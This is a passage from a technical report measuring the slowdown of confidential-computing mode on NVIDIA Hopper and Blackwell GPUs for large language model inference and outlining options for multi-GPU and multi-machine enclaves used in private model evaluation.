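| Synchronous | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s | 1.2% |

Confidential mode lowered throughput by 972 tokens per second, and synchronous scheduling recovered 554 of those, or 57%. The 1.2% in the bottom row is a little misleading because the normal run there also lacks overlap. With synchronous scheduling, the confidential run's throughput was still 9.2% lower than that of the fastest normal run.

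Turning off overlap can make the engine faster in confidential mode. Yin and Wang estimate that overlap saves about 3 milliseconds per step in normal operation. In confidential mode the copies queue up anyway, and managing several of them at once adds about 4 milliseconds. On an H200 they found no such penalty. Confidential mode cancelled the benefit of overlap, and the engine ran at nearly the same speed with overlap on or off.

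The 57% may not be typical even for a B300. In a later series of runs, apparently with the same model, synchronous scheduling recovered only about 22% of the gap at 128 requests and made no difference at 512.

A better fix keeps the overlap by having a separate worker thread wait for the copy. Yin and Wang did this in about 30 lines of vLLM code. With 512 requests, throughput rose from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 in normal operation. The patch closed about half the gap to normal speed at 512 requests and about 31% at 128. Yin and Wang say it recovers up to 92% of the gap, but that figure is the patched speed as a share of normal speed. On an H200, the same idea raised confidential throughput by 6 to 7%.

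Asad and Grunseid got much more from patching SGLang. With Qwen2.5-72B and up to 32 requests, the overhead was indistinguishable from zero. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median overhead was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. They compare this with a 34 to 39% loss on stock SGLang, but that loss was measured on a model one-ninth the size, and a larger model would show a smaller percentage loss anyway. However, they also report that the worker thread cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as in normal operation. They don't name the model, but those times are close to the ones for Qwen3-8B, so the patch probably accounts for most of the improvement.

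The two groups disagree about what software can achieve. Yin and Wang attribute the remaining loss to the hardware, which cannot run copies in parallel within one context, but if that were a general limit, patched SGLang should have hit it too. The loss more likely remains because vLLM also makes six small copies to the GPU at every step, and moving the readback to another thread does not move those copies.

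NVIDIA lists two changes besides the worker thread. One extends CUDA graphs to the stage where the model reads its prompts. The other repairs the autotuner, which times several versions of the same GPU function and keeps the fastest. Confidential mode disables the timer the autotuner normally uses, and Asad and Grunseid found that this timer can even return negative durations. The repaired autotuner reads a clock on the GPU instead. Park and Thans found that SGLang's compilation settings, which rely on autotuning, speed it up normally but slow it down in confidential mode, and the faulty timer may explain why.

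NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance with all three changes in place. Its results cover 14 combinations of load and prompt length. Only two reached 98%, and the average loss was 3.9%. NVIDIA also ran its baseline without an SGLang option that can speed up communication between GPUs, so the loss compared with the fastest normal setup may be larger.

In June 2026 Asad and Grunseid wrote that the worker thread was not yet standard in released engines. Verma and Drean say that TensorRT-LLM has one, and that their early patches to vLLM cut Gemma's overhead by 40% in some experiments. Park and Thans found SGLang worse than vLLM, while Verma and Drean, who used NVIDIA's patches for SGLang, found the opposite. A researcher renting an enclave therefore has reason to ask which engine version it runs.

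### Load, model size and GPU speed

Most of the remaining slowdown is a roughly fixed delay per step, so the percentage loss shrinks as the GPU does more work in each step. Verma and Drean ran Gemma 4 31B on one B300 with stock vLLM and eight requests, and measured a 22% performance loss when prompts and answers were 128 tokens each. The loss was 11% with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 512. On an H200, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 8% and a 70-billion-parameter one lost 1%.

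Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, slowed down more than Mistral-7B. But the Qwen model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 3 billion of 30 billion. It does less arithmetic per token than Mistral-7B, so a fixed delay slows it by a larger percentage.

The same reasoning fits Yin and Wang's results, in which mixture-of-experts models lost 25 to 28% and dense models, which use every parameter for every token, lost 13 to 14%. Yin and Wang think mixture-of-experts models also send more small items between the CPU and GPU. That may explain part of the difference, but the absolute delays look similar. If both of their Gemma models were handling 128 requests, each was delayed by about 9 milliseconds per step.

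Faster GPUs slow down by a larger percentage for the same reason. A workload that lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 lost about 26% on a B300. This probably explains part of the difference between the early Hopper results and the Blackwell ones. The older engines may also have overlapped less work, leaving less overlap for confidential mode to remove.

The overheads above 100% come from an extreme case. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 with stock vLLM on eight B300s, where communication between the GPUs also adds delay. A single request with a short prompt took 118% longer per token. With 32 requests and long prompts, the increase was 49%.

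At the other end, Yin and Wang's 1.1% is weak evidence of how capacity changes. Requests arrived at a fixed rate of 1.19 per second, which the GPU could handle in either mode, so throughput depended mainly on the arrival rate.

A fixed arrival rate that is too high causes the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second and found that confidential mode raised the average wait for a first token by 21.8%. In their other test, the same kind of GPU completed only about 1.5 requests per second even in normal operation, so most of that wait was probably time spent in a growing queue.

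Near full capacity, a modest loss of throughput can make requests wait much longer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and at about 40 in normal operation. At 32 requests, the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal operation. Park and Thans also found that queueing often made the overhead in total response time twice the overhead in throughput.

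### The disagreement over eager mode

The three groups that tested eager mode on Blackwell disagree about whether it increases the overhead of confidential mode. Yin and Wang found that it slowed confidential and non-confidential modes equally. Verma and Drean found that it added 25 to 35 percentage points to vLLM's overhead. Asad and Grunseid also found that it added overhead, using Qwen3.5-9B in vLLM on one B200.

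| Mode | Normal | Confidential | Slowdown | Time for a million tokens in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA graphs | 1,772 tokens/s | 1,179 tokens/s | 1.50x | 14 minutes |
| Eager | 246 tokens/s | 127 tokens/s | 1.94x | 2 hours 11 minutes |

The difference in load probably explains much of the disagreement, since a GPU busy with Yin and Wang's 128 requests can hide launch delays that would show up with Asad and Grunseid's eight. If "equally" means that both of Yin and Wang's runs slowed by the same percentage, the confidential run lost more milliseconds per step because it was slower to begin with.

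Asad and Grunseid's test is the closer match for a researcher working on a few prompts at a time. In that test, confidential mode was a smaller factor in the slowdown than eager mode. Eager mode alone made the model about seven times slower, and confidential mode then nearly doubled the run time, making the model 14 times slower than in a normal run with CUDA graphs.

### Cheap and expensive research

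An evaluator with thousands of fixed prompts has the easiest job because the prompts can run in large batches on a patched engine, where the loss should be a few percent. At NVIDIA's average of 3.9%, a week of computation would take about seven hours longer. On stock SGLang, with the 39% loss that Asad and Grunseid measured, the same work would take eleven and a half days.

Interactive work, in which someone reads each answer before deciding what to try next, slows down more because the GPU has little to do at each step. A researcher can avoid some of this slowdown by planning ahead, for example by running 64 variations of a prompt together. But this doesn't help with a long conversation in which every message depends on the last reply.

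Custom research code may not benefit from the patches. The worker thread is part of the engine's scheduler, so a researcher who writes a separate program to generate text has to solve the same problem again. Such programs often copy a value to the CPU after every token, to log it or to decide what to do next, and each copy can leave the GPU idle. Keeping the values in GPU memory and copying them together at the end avoids most of the waiting. Many tools that read activations have a further difficulty because they need eager mode.

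Speculative decoding can also increase the overhead of confidential mode. A fast helper predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them in one pass. This normally speeds up single requests, but it requires extra exchanges between the CPU and GPU. On one Blackwell GPU, Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead from 21–26% to about 70%. In Yin and Wang's tests, a model that relied heavily on it ran up to 2.42 times slower in confidential mode, and the slowdown was greatest for a single request.

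Speculative decoding can still be worth leaving on in confidential mode. If confidential mode adds 25% to the time per token without speculative decoding and 70% with it, the speedup factor from speculative decoding falls to about 74% of its normal value (1.25 divided by 1.70). A version that doubles the speed of a normal run would still make a confidential run about 1.5 times faster, but one that normally gives less than about 1.36 times the speed would slow it down.

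## Splitting a model across the GPUs of one machine

The largest open models do not fit on one GPU. Qwen3.5-397B takes about 400 GB at one byte per parameter, and a B300 has 288 GB of memory. A model this size has to run on several GPUs, so the enclave has to cover all of them and the links between them.

### From one GPU per enclave to eight

Confidential mode originally allowed only one GPU per confidential VM. NVIDIA (2025) still listed this limit for Blackwell in its August release notes for driver 580, and called it temporary. A server can host several VMs, each with its own GPU, but the GPUs cannot exchange data directly. Yin and Wang found that with NVLink off, communication between GPUs fell back to an ordinary network protocol at about 10 MB/s, which is far too slow for running a split model.

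NVIDIA's solution for Hopper was Protected PCIe, which became generally available in 2025 with driver 570. One confidential VM receives all eight H100s or H200s in a server, together with the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. Protected PCIe still encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but NVIDIA removed encryption from NVLink to improve performance. An attacker who tapped the wiring between the GPUs could therefore read the data passing over it. A tenant also has to take the whole machine, since NVIDIA supports no smaller grouping.

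Protected PCIe limits what custom software can do. According to NVIDIA, it supports only NVIDIA's own communication library, NCCL, and separate processes cannot share GPU memory through CUDA's usual mechanism. It also can't replace its encryption keys during a run. Each encrypted copy between CPU and GPU uses up a counter value, and an application that runs out of values crashes, so long-running work may require restarting the VM.

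Blackwell GPUs have encryption circuits in NVLink, which makes smaller enclaves possible on a shared machine. The August 2025 driver did not yet support this. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption. The operator can now divide a server into partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang's B300 server had 15 permitted partitions: one with eight GPUs, two with four, four with two and eight with one. Activating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds.

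| Arrangement | GPUs per enclave | Traffic between GPUs | Driver | What attestation covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU, Hopper or Blackwell | 1 | None over NVLink | 580 or later for Blackwell | The VM and its GPU |
| Protected PCIe, Hopper | 8 | Unencrypted | 570 or later | The VM, the GPUs and the switches |
| Multi-GPU mode, Blackwell | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | Encrypted | 590 or later | The VM and the GPUs, but not the software that sets up the switches |

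The Blackwell mode was still unreliable in the first half of 2026. A February log in the forum thread *NVIDIA B200* shows a user's confidential VM in which single-GPU programs worked but every multi-GPU program failed immediately. Yin and Wang got two GPUs exchanging data at 510 GB/s, about 45 times the speed of the encrypted path from the CPU. They also ran two separate two-GPU enclaves at once, and each could see only its own GPUs. But a container software problem kept them from running a workload on four GPUs, and a bug in the host's switch software kept them from testing eight. By June, Asad and Grunseid had run large models on eight Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, as had Verma and Drean.

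### The unverified switch software

A program called Fabric Manager controls which GPUs can reach each other on a shared Blackwell server. It runs on the operator's side and sets up the NVSwitch chips before the tenant's VM starts. Yin and Wang point out that a tenant cannot verify Fabric Manager, its configuration, or the routing tables it writes into the switches. The tenant can verify the VM and each GPU, and can see from inside the VM whether its NVLink connections look healthy.

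A dishonest operator who rerouted the traffic would presumably get only encrypted data, but could still cut the links and might learn something from the volume and timing of the traffic. Yin and Wang report no attack, but they suggest signing the routing tables and running Fabric Manager in its own VM that tenants can attest.

Both generations leave the model owner with a weakness. Protected PCIe lets the owner verify the switches but leaves the data on the links readable. Blackwell encrypts that data, but the owner has to trust the software that controls the switches. Blackwell's weakness is probably smaller for an owner worried about the machine's operator, because rerouting encrypted traffic doesn't reveal the weights.

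### How much a split model sends between GPUs

In tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a slice of every layer. Each computes a partial result, and the GPUs add these up in an operation called all-reduce, which leaves all of them with the total. A typical language model needs two all-reduces per layer, one after the attention block and one after the feed-forward block.

The hypothetical model from earlier has 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte activations per layer. Every token requires 200 all-reduces, each combining 20 KB of numbers. In the common ring method, the GPUs pass pieces of the data around a circle. With eight GPUs, each sends 35 KB per all-reduce, or 7 MB per token.

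The time GPUs spend exchanging data depends on how many tokens the model processes at once. When it writes an answer to one user, it processes one token at a time, so each all-reduce moves very little data and the time needed to start it matters most. When it reads an 8,000-token prompt, it processes many tokens together and each GPU sends 56 GB in total, which takes about 0.11 seconds at the 510 GB/s that Yin and Wang measured.

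Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of the subnetworks, called experts. It places the experts on different GPUs. At each layer, an exchange called all-to-all sends a token's activations to the GPUs that hold its experts and returns the results. If the hypothetical model used eight experts per token, at most 320 KB would cross the links per layer, compared with a total of 560 KB for all eight GPUs in tensor parallelism. However, the messages are smaller and less regular, so delays in starting them matter more.

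Expert parallelism divides the experts but not the attention part of each layer. The GPUs can split attention by tensor parallelism, or each can keep a full copy of the attention weights and handle attention for its own share of the conversations. Full copies take more memory but need no all-reduce for attention.

Pipeline parallelism sends the least data between GPUs, because each GPU holds a block of consecutive layers and passes a token's activations to the next GPU only at the end of its block. Asad and Grunseid expect it to have almost no overhead in confidential mode but don't report testing this. It is slow for a single conversation, with or without confidential mode, because only one GPU works at a time.

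### Measurements of the links

Blackwell's encryption modestly reduces NVLink's bandwidth. Asad and Grunseid tested four B200s and found that copies between GPUs were 11 to 12% slower when the GPUs' dedicated copy engines moved the data, and 18% slower when ordinary GPU functions did. All-reduce through NCCL fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, and all-to-all fell from 149 to 130 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid describe both drops as 10%, but the speeds they report give drops of 16% and 13%.

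An 18% loss of bandwidth adds about 0.02 seconds for the 8,000-token prompt above. Bandwidth is therefore unlikely to be a serious problem for running a model, although training exchanges much more data.

Small messages slow down much more. The median delay for a short write from one GPU to another rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Verma and Drean measured a similar fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds for each exchange of up to 1 MB on Blackwell, and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Hopper's NVLink is unencrypted, so encryption can't be the cause. They attribute the delay to work that the GPU's secure firmware does for every operation between GPUs, and think it will be hard to remove in software.

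The 120 all-reduces in a 60-layer model would add 1.2 to 1.8 milliseconds per token if each added 10 to 15 microseconds. But Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that a good inference engine avoids most of this delay. They ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, on eight B200s with tensor parallelism. With confidential mode off and one request at a time, the model took about 5.8 milliseconds per token, so the delay would have added 20 to 30%. With confidential mode on, it ran 2.4% faster, a difference within the noise.

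The fixed cost may come largely from launching each exchange as a separate command. That cost is close to the 12 microseconds that confidential mode adds to any kernel launch on a B200, and MiniMax ran with CUDA graphs, which avoid most launches. If so, the delay will mostly affect research code that runs in eager mode.

### Why Blackwell loses multicast

An NVSwitch chip can do part of an all-reduce itself. Each GPU sends its partial result to the switch once, and the switch adds the results and sends the total back to every GPU. This reduces traffic on the links and frees the GPUs for other work. NVIDIA calls it NVLink SHARP, and programs use it through a feature called multicast.

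The switch cannot add encrypted numbers. Verma and Drean explain that Blackwell's confidential mode treats the switch as untrusted, so it receives only encrypted data and NVIDIA disables multicast. The GPUs go back to exchanging data directly and doing the additions themselves. With a ring, an all-reduce among *N* GPUs takes 2*N* − 2 steps, or 14 for eight GPUs and 6 for four. NVIDIA's *3x Faster AllReduce with NVSwitch and TensorRT-LLM MultiShot* advertises communication up to three times as fast with a method that uses the switch, which suggests a rough upper limit of threefold on the slowdown for all-reduce. Expert parallelism loses little, because it sends messages to particular GPUs and does not need the switch to add anything.

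It is uncertain whether multicast explains Hopper's lower overhead, which Verma and Drean put at about 14% under full load, compared with 25 to 30% on Blackwell. They say Hopper keeps multicast because Protected PCIe includes the switches in the enclave, but NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the multicast functions as unsupported in Protected PCIe too. Verma and Drean used a later driver, version 595, which may have enabled the functions, but they don't report a direct test.

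Losing multicast also disabled an optimization in SGLang, but this was easier to fix. Inference engines often save time by combining an all-reduce and the calculation that follows it into one GPU function. SGLang's version requested multicast memory at startup, and without it the engine used slower separate functions. NVIDIA's patch gives the combined function ordinary shared GPU memory instead, so it works in confidential mode without the switch's multicast support.

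### The reported 61% regression

The worst figure attributed to missing multicast is a 61% regression for Qwen3.5-397B in SGLang. *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, an AI-generated article on gentic.news, attributes the figure to a GitHub ticket from the cloud company Verda, passed on by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The article doesn't give the number of GPUs or requests, or specify whether 61% means lost throughput or added latency. It attributes the whole regression to the missing multicast and concludes that no patch can fix it.

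That conclusion was probably wrong. Stock SGLang lost 34 to 39% of its throughput on a single B200, where there is no traffic between GPUs, so the blocking copies described earlier could have caused a large part of the 61%. In NVIDIA's tests, the same model lost only 1.0 to 7.5% with patched software. The patches were pull requests 28251 in SGLang, which includes the new memory for the combined function, and 3638 in FlashInfer, a library of GPU functions.

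Multicast is still disabled, but the patched software should avoid most of the regression. NVIDIA doesn't say whether it used Verda's set-up, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

### Why one large model loses 3% and another loses half

The two most detailed tests on several Blackwell GPUs seem to contradict each other. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7 on B200s with patched SGLang, and Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 on B300s with stock vLLM. Both used tensor parallelism. The table gives the throughput lost in confidential mode.

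| Requests at once | MiniMax, 8 GPUs | MiniMax, 4 GPUs | Kimi, 8 GPUs | Kimi, 4 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None measurable | Not given | 54% | 41% |
| 32 | About 3% | 1.5% | 30% | Not given |
| 128 | 5.4% | Not given | 32% | 27% |

The MiniMax figures for 32 requests are the most reliable because they are medians of five runs in each mode. The eight-GPU test was also done twice, with losses of 2.8% and 3.6%. Most of the other figures come from single runs. Verma and Drean also give 48% for Kimi with one request, but 54% agrees better with the 118% increase in latency they report.

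Both models used the same encrypted links without multicast, so the links can't explain why Kimi lost half its throughput on one request and MiniMax lost nothing. The engine is the more likely reason, because stock vLLM has the blocking copies and many separate launches described earlier, while patched SGLang avoids most of both. Verma and Drean's other results support this explanation. TensorRT-LLM, which has similar fixes, reduced the added latency to about 1% in the best case, apparently even for Kimi.

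The effect of load also fits this explanation. Kimi's loss shrinks as requests are added, which is expected if the delay per step is fixed. MiniMax's loss grows from nothing to about 5%, probably because the patches have removed most of the fixed delay and the remaining loss comes mainly from encrypted traffic, which increases with the number of requests.

Kimi loses more on eight GPUs than on four. A ring all-reduce takes more steps with more GPUs. Eight GPUs also finish the arithmetic sooner, so the same delay is a larger share of the total time. Verma and Drean attribute the larger loss to more exchanges per token, but the number of all-reduces is the same.

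### Short answers and long prompts

MiniMax's loss depends heavily on the length of its answers. Asad and Grunseid tested different answer lengths on eight GPUs, with 32 requests at a time and prompts of 1,024 tokens. Dividing the tokens in progress by the throughput they reported gives the average time per request.

| Answer length | Normal | Confidential | Added time | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
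| 256 tokens | 4.8 s | 5.6 s | 0.8 s | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 7.1 s | 7.9 s | 0.8 s | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 12.8 s | 13.8 s | 1.0 s | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 25.9 s | 26.2 s | 0.3 s | 1.1% |

The last row comes from a single pair of runs, but repeated tests at the same length imply that confidential mode adds 0.7 to 0.9 seconds. It therefore seems to add a little under a second to each request, however long the answer. An evaluation of multiple-choice questions, with answers of a few tokens, would probably lose more than 14%, while one that asks for long chains of reasoning would lose very little.

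A delay that occurs once per request, such as extra work on the CPU when a prompt arrives, fits these results better than Asad and Grunseid's explanation. They attribute the added time to encrypted all-reduces while the model processes its prompts, but then longer prompts should add more time. In the same set of tests, prompts of 4,096 tokens with 1,024-token answers added only about 0.5 seconds, and prompts of 32,768 tokens, with 16 requests at a time, added nothing measurable. The all-reduces also move too little data to explain the added time. Even the larger hypothetical model above would need only about 0.1 seconds more to exchange the activations for 32 prompts of 1,024 tokens.

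A different test by the same authors does support their explanation. They turned off overlapped scheduling and some of the CUDA graphs, then compared two ways of splitting a model as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. MiniMax ran on four GPUs with attention split across pairs, and its loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5%. Qwen3.5-397B ran on eight GPUs that each handled attention separately, and its loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. The time added to each request rose from 0.7 to 3.1 seconds for MiniMax and stayed near one second for Qwen.

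They conclude that long prompts favour expert parallelism with separate attention. This is plausible, but the two tests used different models and different numbers of GPUs. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the eight-GPU MiniMax test, which split attention even more widely and lost nothing on its longest prompts. Researchers working with long documents should try both arrangements on the model they plan to use.

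### Using fewer GPUs per copy of the model

The advice to use no more GPUs than a model needs has better support. In confidential mode with 32 requests, four B200s ran MiniMax at 2,420 tokens per second and eight ran it at about 2,500. Two copies on four GPUs each could therefore serve 64 requests at about 4,840 tokens per second. One copy spread over all eight GPUs reached 3,942 with the same number of requests. Verma and Drean recommend the same approach for work that needs quick replies.

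Separate copies would also suit outside evaluation, because Blackwell's partitions let an operator give each of two research teams its own four-GPU enclave on the same server. On Hopper, Protected PCIe ties all eight GPUs to one confidential VM, so two teams would have to share that VM or take turns. With separate enclaves, each team's model has to fit on four GPUs. MiniMax-M2.7 fits easily in the four-bit format that Asad and Grunseid used, at a little over 100 GB of weights, but a model with a few trillion parameters may need all eight GPUs or more than one server.

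## Connecting several machines into one enclave

The largest confidential VM that NVIDIA supports on its Hopper and Blackwell servers has eight GPUs. Some models and most large-scale training need more than eight, and GPUs in different servers have to exchange data over a network.

The CPUs normally take almost no part in this exchange. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card read data from one machine's memory and a second card write it into another's, without either CPU handling the data. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA does the same for GPU memory. The sending card fetches data from its GPU over PCIe, and the receiving card writes it into the other GPU's memory. AI servers often have one fast network card per GPU, so all eight GPUs can send at once.

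Confidential mode prevents a network card from accessing GPU memory directly, because the GPU's hardware firewall blocks the card like any other outside device. NVIDIA's operations guide for its confidential products (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA, the feature that provides this access, as unsupported. The guide covers single-GPU enclaves and Protected PCIe on Hopper, but Asad and Grunseid reported the same block on Blackwell in June 2026.

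### The detour through both processors

Without GPUDirect RDMA, data travels from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and from there to the other GPU:

1. The first GPU encrypts the data and writes it to a bounce buffer. The CPU decrypts it into the confidential VM's private memory.
2. The CPU encrypts the data again for the network, with a key that it shares with the other machine.
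3. The second CPU decrypts the data on arrival and encrypts it once more for its own GPU.
4. The second GPU fetches the data from a bounce buffer and decrypts it.

Each GPU shares its keys only with its own confidential VM, so the first machine can't forward its GPU's encrypted data unchanged. The CPUs therefore do four of the six encryption and decryption steps.

Asad and Grunseid describe this detour but do not measure it, though their single-machine figures allow an estimate. Suppose a program has to move 10 GB from a GPU in one machine to a GPU in another, and each machine has a network card rated at 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s.

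| Stage | Direct route | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPU to CPU, at 10 GB/s | None | 1.0 s |
| Encryption for the network, on one CPU core at 13.9 GB/s | None | 0.7 s |
| Network, at 50 GB/s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Decryption on arrival, on one core | None | 0.7 s |
| CPU to GPU, at 10 GB/s | None | 1.0 s |
| Total, one stage after another | 0.2 s | 3.6 s |

A well-written program would split the data into pieces and run the stages at the same time, so that only the slowest stage limits the speed. The transfer would then take about one second, five times as long as the direct route. A newer card rated at 800 gigabits per second would widen the gap to ten times, because it would halve the direct route's time without speeding up the encrypted path.

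Using several CUDA contexts, as Yin and Wang did on a B300, might narrow the gap. But at higher speeds, the CPU would also need several cores per GPU to encrypt the network traffic.

This limit affects large inference services that use prefill/decode disaggregation, in which some machines read the prompts and others write the answers. The first group then has to send the second its cache of the conversation, which can take up gigabytes. Asad and Grunseid call this a harder integration problem under confidential mode. They expect GPUDirect RDMA to return once both the GPU and the network card support TDISP, the standard that gives a verified device direct access to an enclave.

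### Which NVIDIA systems can form a larger enclave

Workshop Labs states that neither Hopper nor Blackwell supports enclaves that span machines. NVIDIA's documentation is consistent with this for ordinary servers, since Nertney and Mandakolathur give the eight-GPU limit for Blackwell and NVIDIA repeated it in 2026.

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 racks each contain many separate computers, with 36 CPUs among them, but NVLink connects all 72 Blackwell GPUs in the rack. Any GPU can send data to any other over NVLink without a network card. Losing GPUDirect RDMA would therefore affect traffic between servers or racks joined by a network, but not this NVLink traffic.

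Some vendors advertise the existing racks as confidential. Supermicro's *Secure AI* describes both the GB300 NVL72 rack and an eight-GPU B300 server this way, and says Intel TDX or AMD SEV protects the CPU side. That can be true only of the server, because the rack's CPUs are NVIDIA Grace chips, which use neither technology.

Grace is an Arm processor, and Arm's counterpart to TDX is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, Grace doesn't support CCA because NVIDIA finalised the chip's design before Arm had fully ratified the architecture. The question was about an older system that pairs Grace with a Hopper GPU, but the GB200 and GB300 also use Grace.

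Another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, suggests the opposite. It concerns the GB10, a small Grace-Blackwell chip that lacks confidential computing. A user asked whether all Grace-Blackwell chips, including the GB200, lack it too, and was told that the limitation was specific to the GB10.

The rest of the evidence favours the first thread. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs need an Intel CPU with TDX or an AMD CPU with SEV. NVIDIA's list of hardware for confidential containers (packaged programs that run inside confidential VMs) includes the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 but neither rack. The omission is weak evidence by itself, because the list also leaves out the B300, which NVIDIA supports elsewhere. VentureBeat describes the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first rack-scale platform to offer confidential computing across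 CPUs, GPUs and NVLink.

The GPUs in a GB200 or GB300 rack may well be able to encrypt their traffic, but without a confidential VM on the CPUs, the operator could read whatever passes through main memory, including the weights as they load. A model owner who is offered such a rack as an enclave should ask for an attestation report that covers the CPUs.

### What Vera Rubin promises

NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack it announced in January 2026, as a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the links between them. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts all of those links.

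This would be a large change for an outside researcher, because a model split over dozens of GPUs could run inside one protected system with no network traffic between its parts. Data transfer between the CPU and GPU may also improve. NVIDIA attributes the rack's "near-unencrypted performance" partly to NVLink-C2C, a direct connection between the two. If that connection encrypts data in hardware, the CPU would no longer have to encrypt each copy in software.

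In *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, Roach (2026) reports seeing a working rack run OpenAI workloads in NVIDIA's own laboratory in July. The cloud company Lambda planned to offer clusters of these racks in the second half of 2026. Neither report shows that a customer can rent one in confidential mode, and as of early December NVIDIA's description of the protected rack included no shipping date, rental offer or test results. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed, but that figure comes from tests on a Blackwell server, so the rack's performance as an enclave is still only a manufacturer's claim.

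Whether the NVLink switches are inside the trusted part of the system could matter a good deal. If they are not, as on Blackwell, they can't add up partial results for the GPUs, and a ring all-reduce would take 142 steps among 72 GPUs, compared with 14 among eight. Engineers would avoid such a long ring by using a different method or splitting each layer over fewer GPUs, but the example shows how a small delay per step could add up at this scale. NVIDIA includes the "interconnects" in the security domain but doesn't specify whether the switches can read the data.

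The protected domain also ends at the rack, so a training run spread over several racks would still use a network. NVIDIA doesn't mention GPUDirect RDMA in its description of this domain or in its description of Confidential Bare Metal, a newer option that lets an AI company control and verify whole servers in someone else's data centre. Confidential Bare Metal keeps the data centre's owner out of the trusted system, but it doesn't by itself combine the servers into one enclave.

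### Linking separate enclaves

On current hardware, the alternative is to give each machine its own enclave and have the enclaves verify one another. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes the method this requires, as used between a user and an enclave. When the enclave starts, it generates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report. A user who has checked the report can be sure that a connection made with that key ends inside the approved software, not just at some machine that can present a valid report.

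Two enclaves could connect in the same way:

1. Each machine starts a confidential VM with its own GPUs and creates a key pair.
2. Each VM sends the other a random number, which the other must include in its attestation report. This prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.
3. Each VM checks the other's signature and compares its measurements with a list that the model's owner has approved.
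4. The VMs use the verified keys to set up an encrypted connection, and the software begins to exchange activations over it.

The owner could also give each machine only the key to its own share of the weights. A flaw in one enclave would then expose only part of the model. It would still expose the data passing through that enclave, so the secrecy of a researcher's prompts would depend on every machine in the group.

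Encryption does not hide the size and timing of the messages. If each message contains the activations for a known number of tokens, an operator watching the network could work out how many activations the model has per layer, which its owner may prefer to keep secret. Padding the messages to a standard size would prevent this but increase traffic.

Trask and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety prompts in an enclave with one H100. They have not yet tried linked enclaves, and they name clusters of many confidential nodes with encrypted connections as the next milestone. In their pilot, legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing overhead. That may not hold for a linked system, where a GPU sometimes has to wait for data from another machine.

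### Choosing a split that sends little data

The slowdown from linking enclaves depends mainly on how often the machines exchange data. With two machines, a pipeline split needs one exchange per token, while a tensor split needs two per layer.

In the hypothetical 100-layer model from earlier, each exchange involves 20 KB per token. The estimates below assume two eight-GPU servers whose GPUs share the copying equally. Copying a small amount of data takes about 40 microseconds out of a GPU and 31 microseconds into one, and large copies run at 10 GB/s. The estimates exclude the time for network transfer and encryption, so real delays would be longer.

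| Split between the two servers | Exchanges per token | Copying time for each new token | Copying time for an 8,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 1 | 0.07 ms | 4 ms |
| Tensor | 200 | 14 ms | 0.8 s |

If the model normally took 20 milliseconds per token, the pipeline split would add less than 1% in copying time and the tensor split would add about 70%. The tensor split would probably also prevent the program from recording each step as one CUDA graph, because the CPUs have to handle data in the middle of every layer. This would add launch delays.

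Engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server because even a direct network connection is slower than NVLink, so avoiding a tensor split between servers loses little. Services that spread a mixture-of-experts model over many machines would lose more, because expert parallelism needs about as many exchanges as a tensor split.

The software can keep both machines of a pipeline busy by alternating two groups of requests between them, so that each machine always has one group to process. This works well for a large batch of prompts but not for a researcher holding a single conversation, who pays for sixteen GPUs and uses eight at a time. Taking gradients would double the number of exchanges, because the backward pass crosses between the machines too.

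### Compressing the model to fit one server

Quantization, or storing each parameter in fewer bits, can remove the need for a network between servers. A server with eight B300s has about 2.3 TB of GPU memory. A model with three trillion parameters needs 3 TB at one byte per parameter, which would require a second server. At four bits per parameter, it needs 1.5 TB and fits on one server with room left for the cache.

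Compressing a model by rounding its weights changes its activations slightly and sometimes its answers, so a researcher who finds a weakness in the compressed copy, or fails to find one, has to check whether the result holds for the original. This matters less if the company serves the compressed version to its customers, since evaluators should then test that version. Interpretability research is more affected because the small differences in activations may be what the researcher is studying. For that work, a pipeline over two linked enclaves would be slower and harder to set up but would leave the weights unchanged.

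## Fitting and loading the largest models

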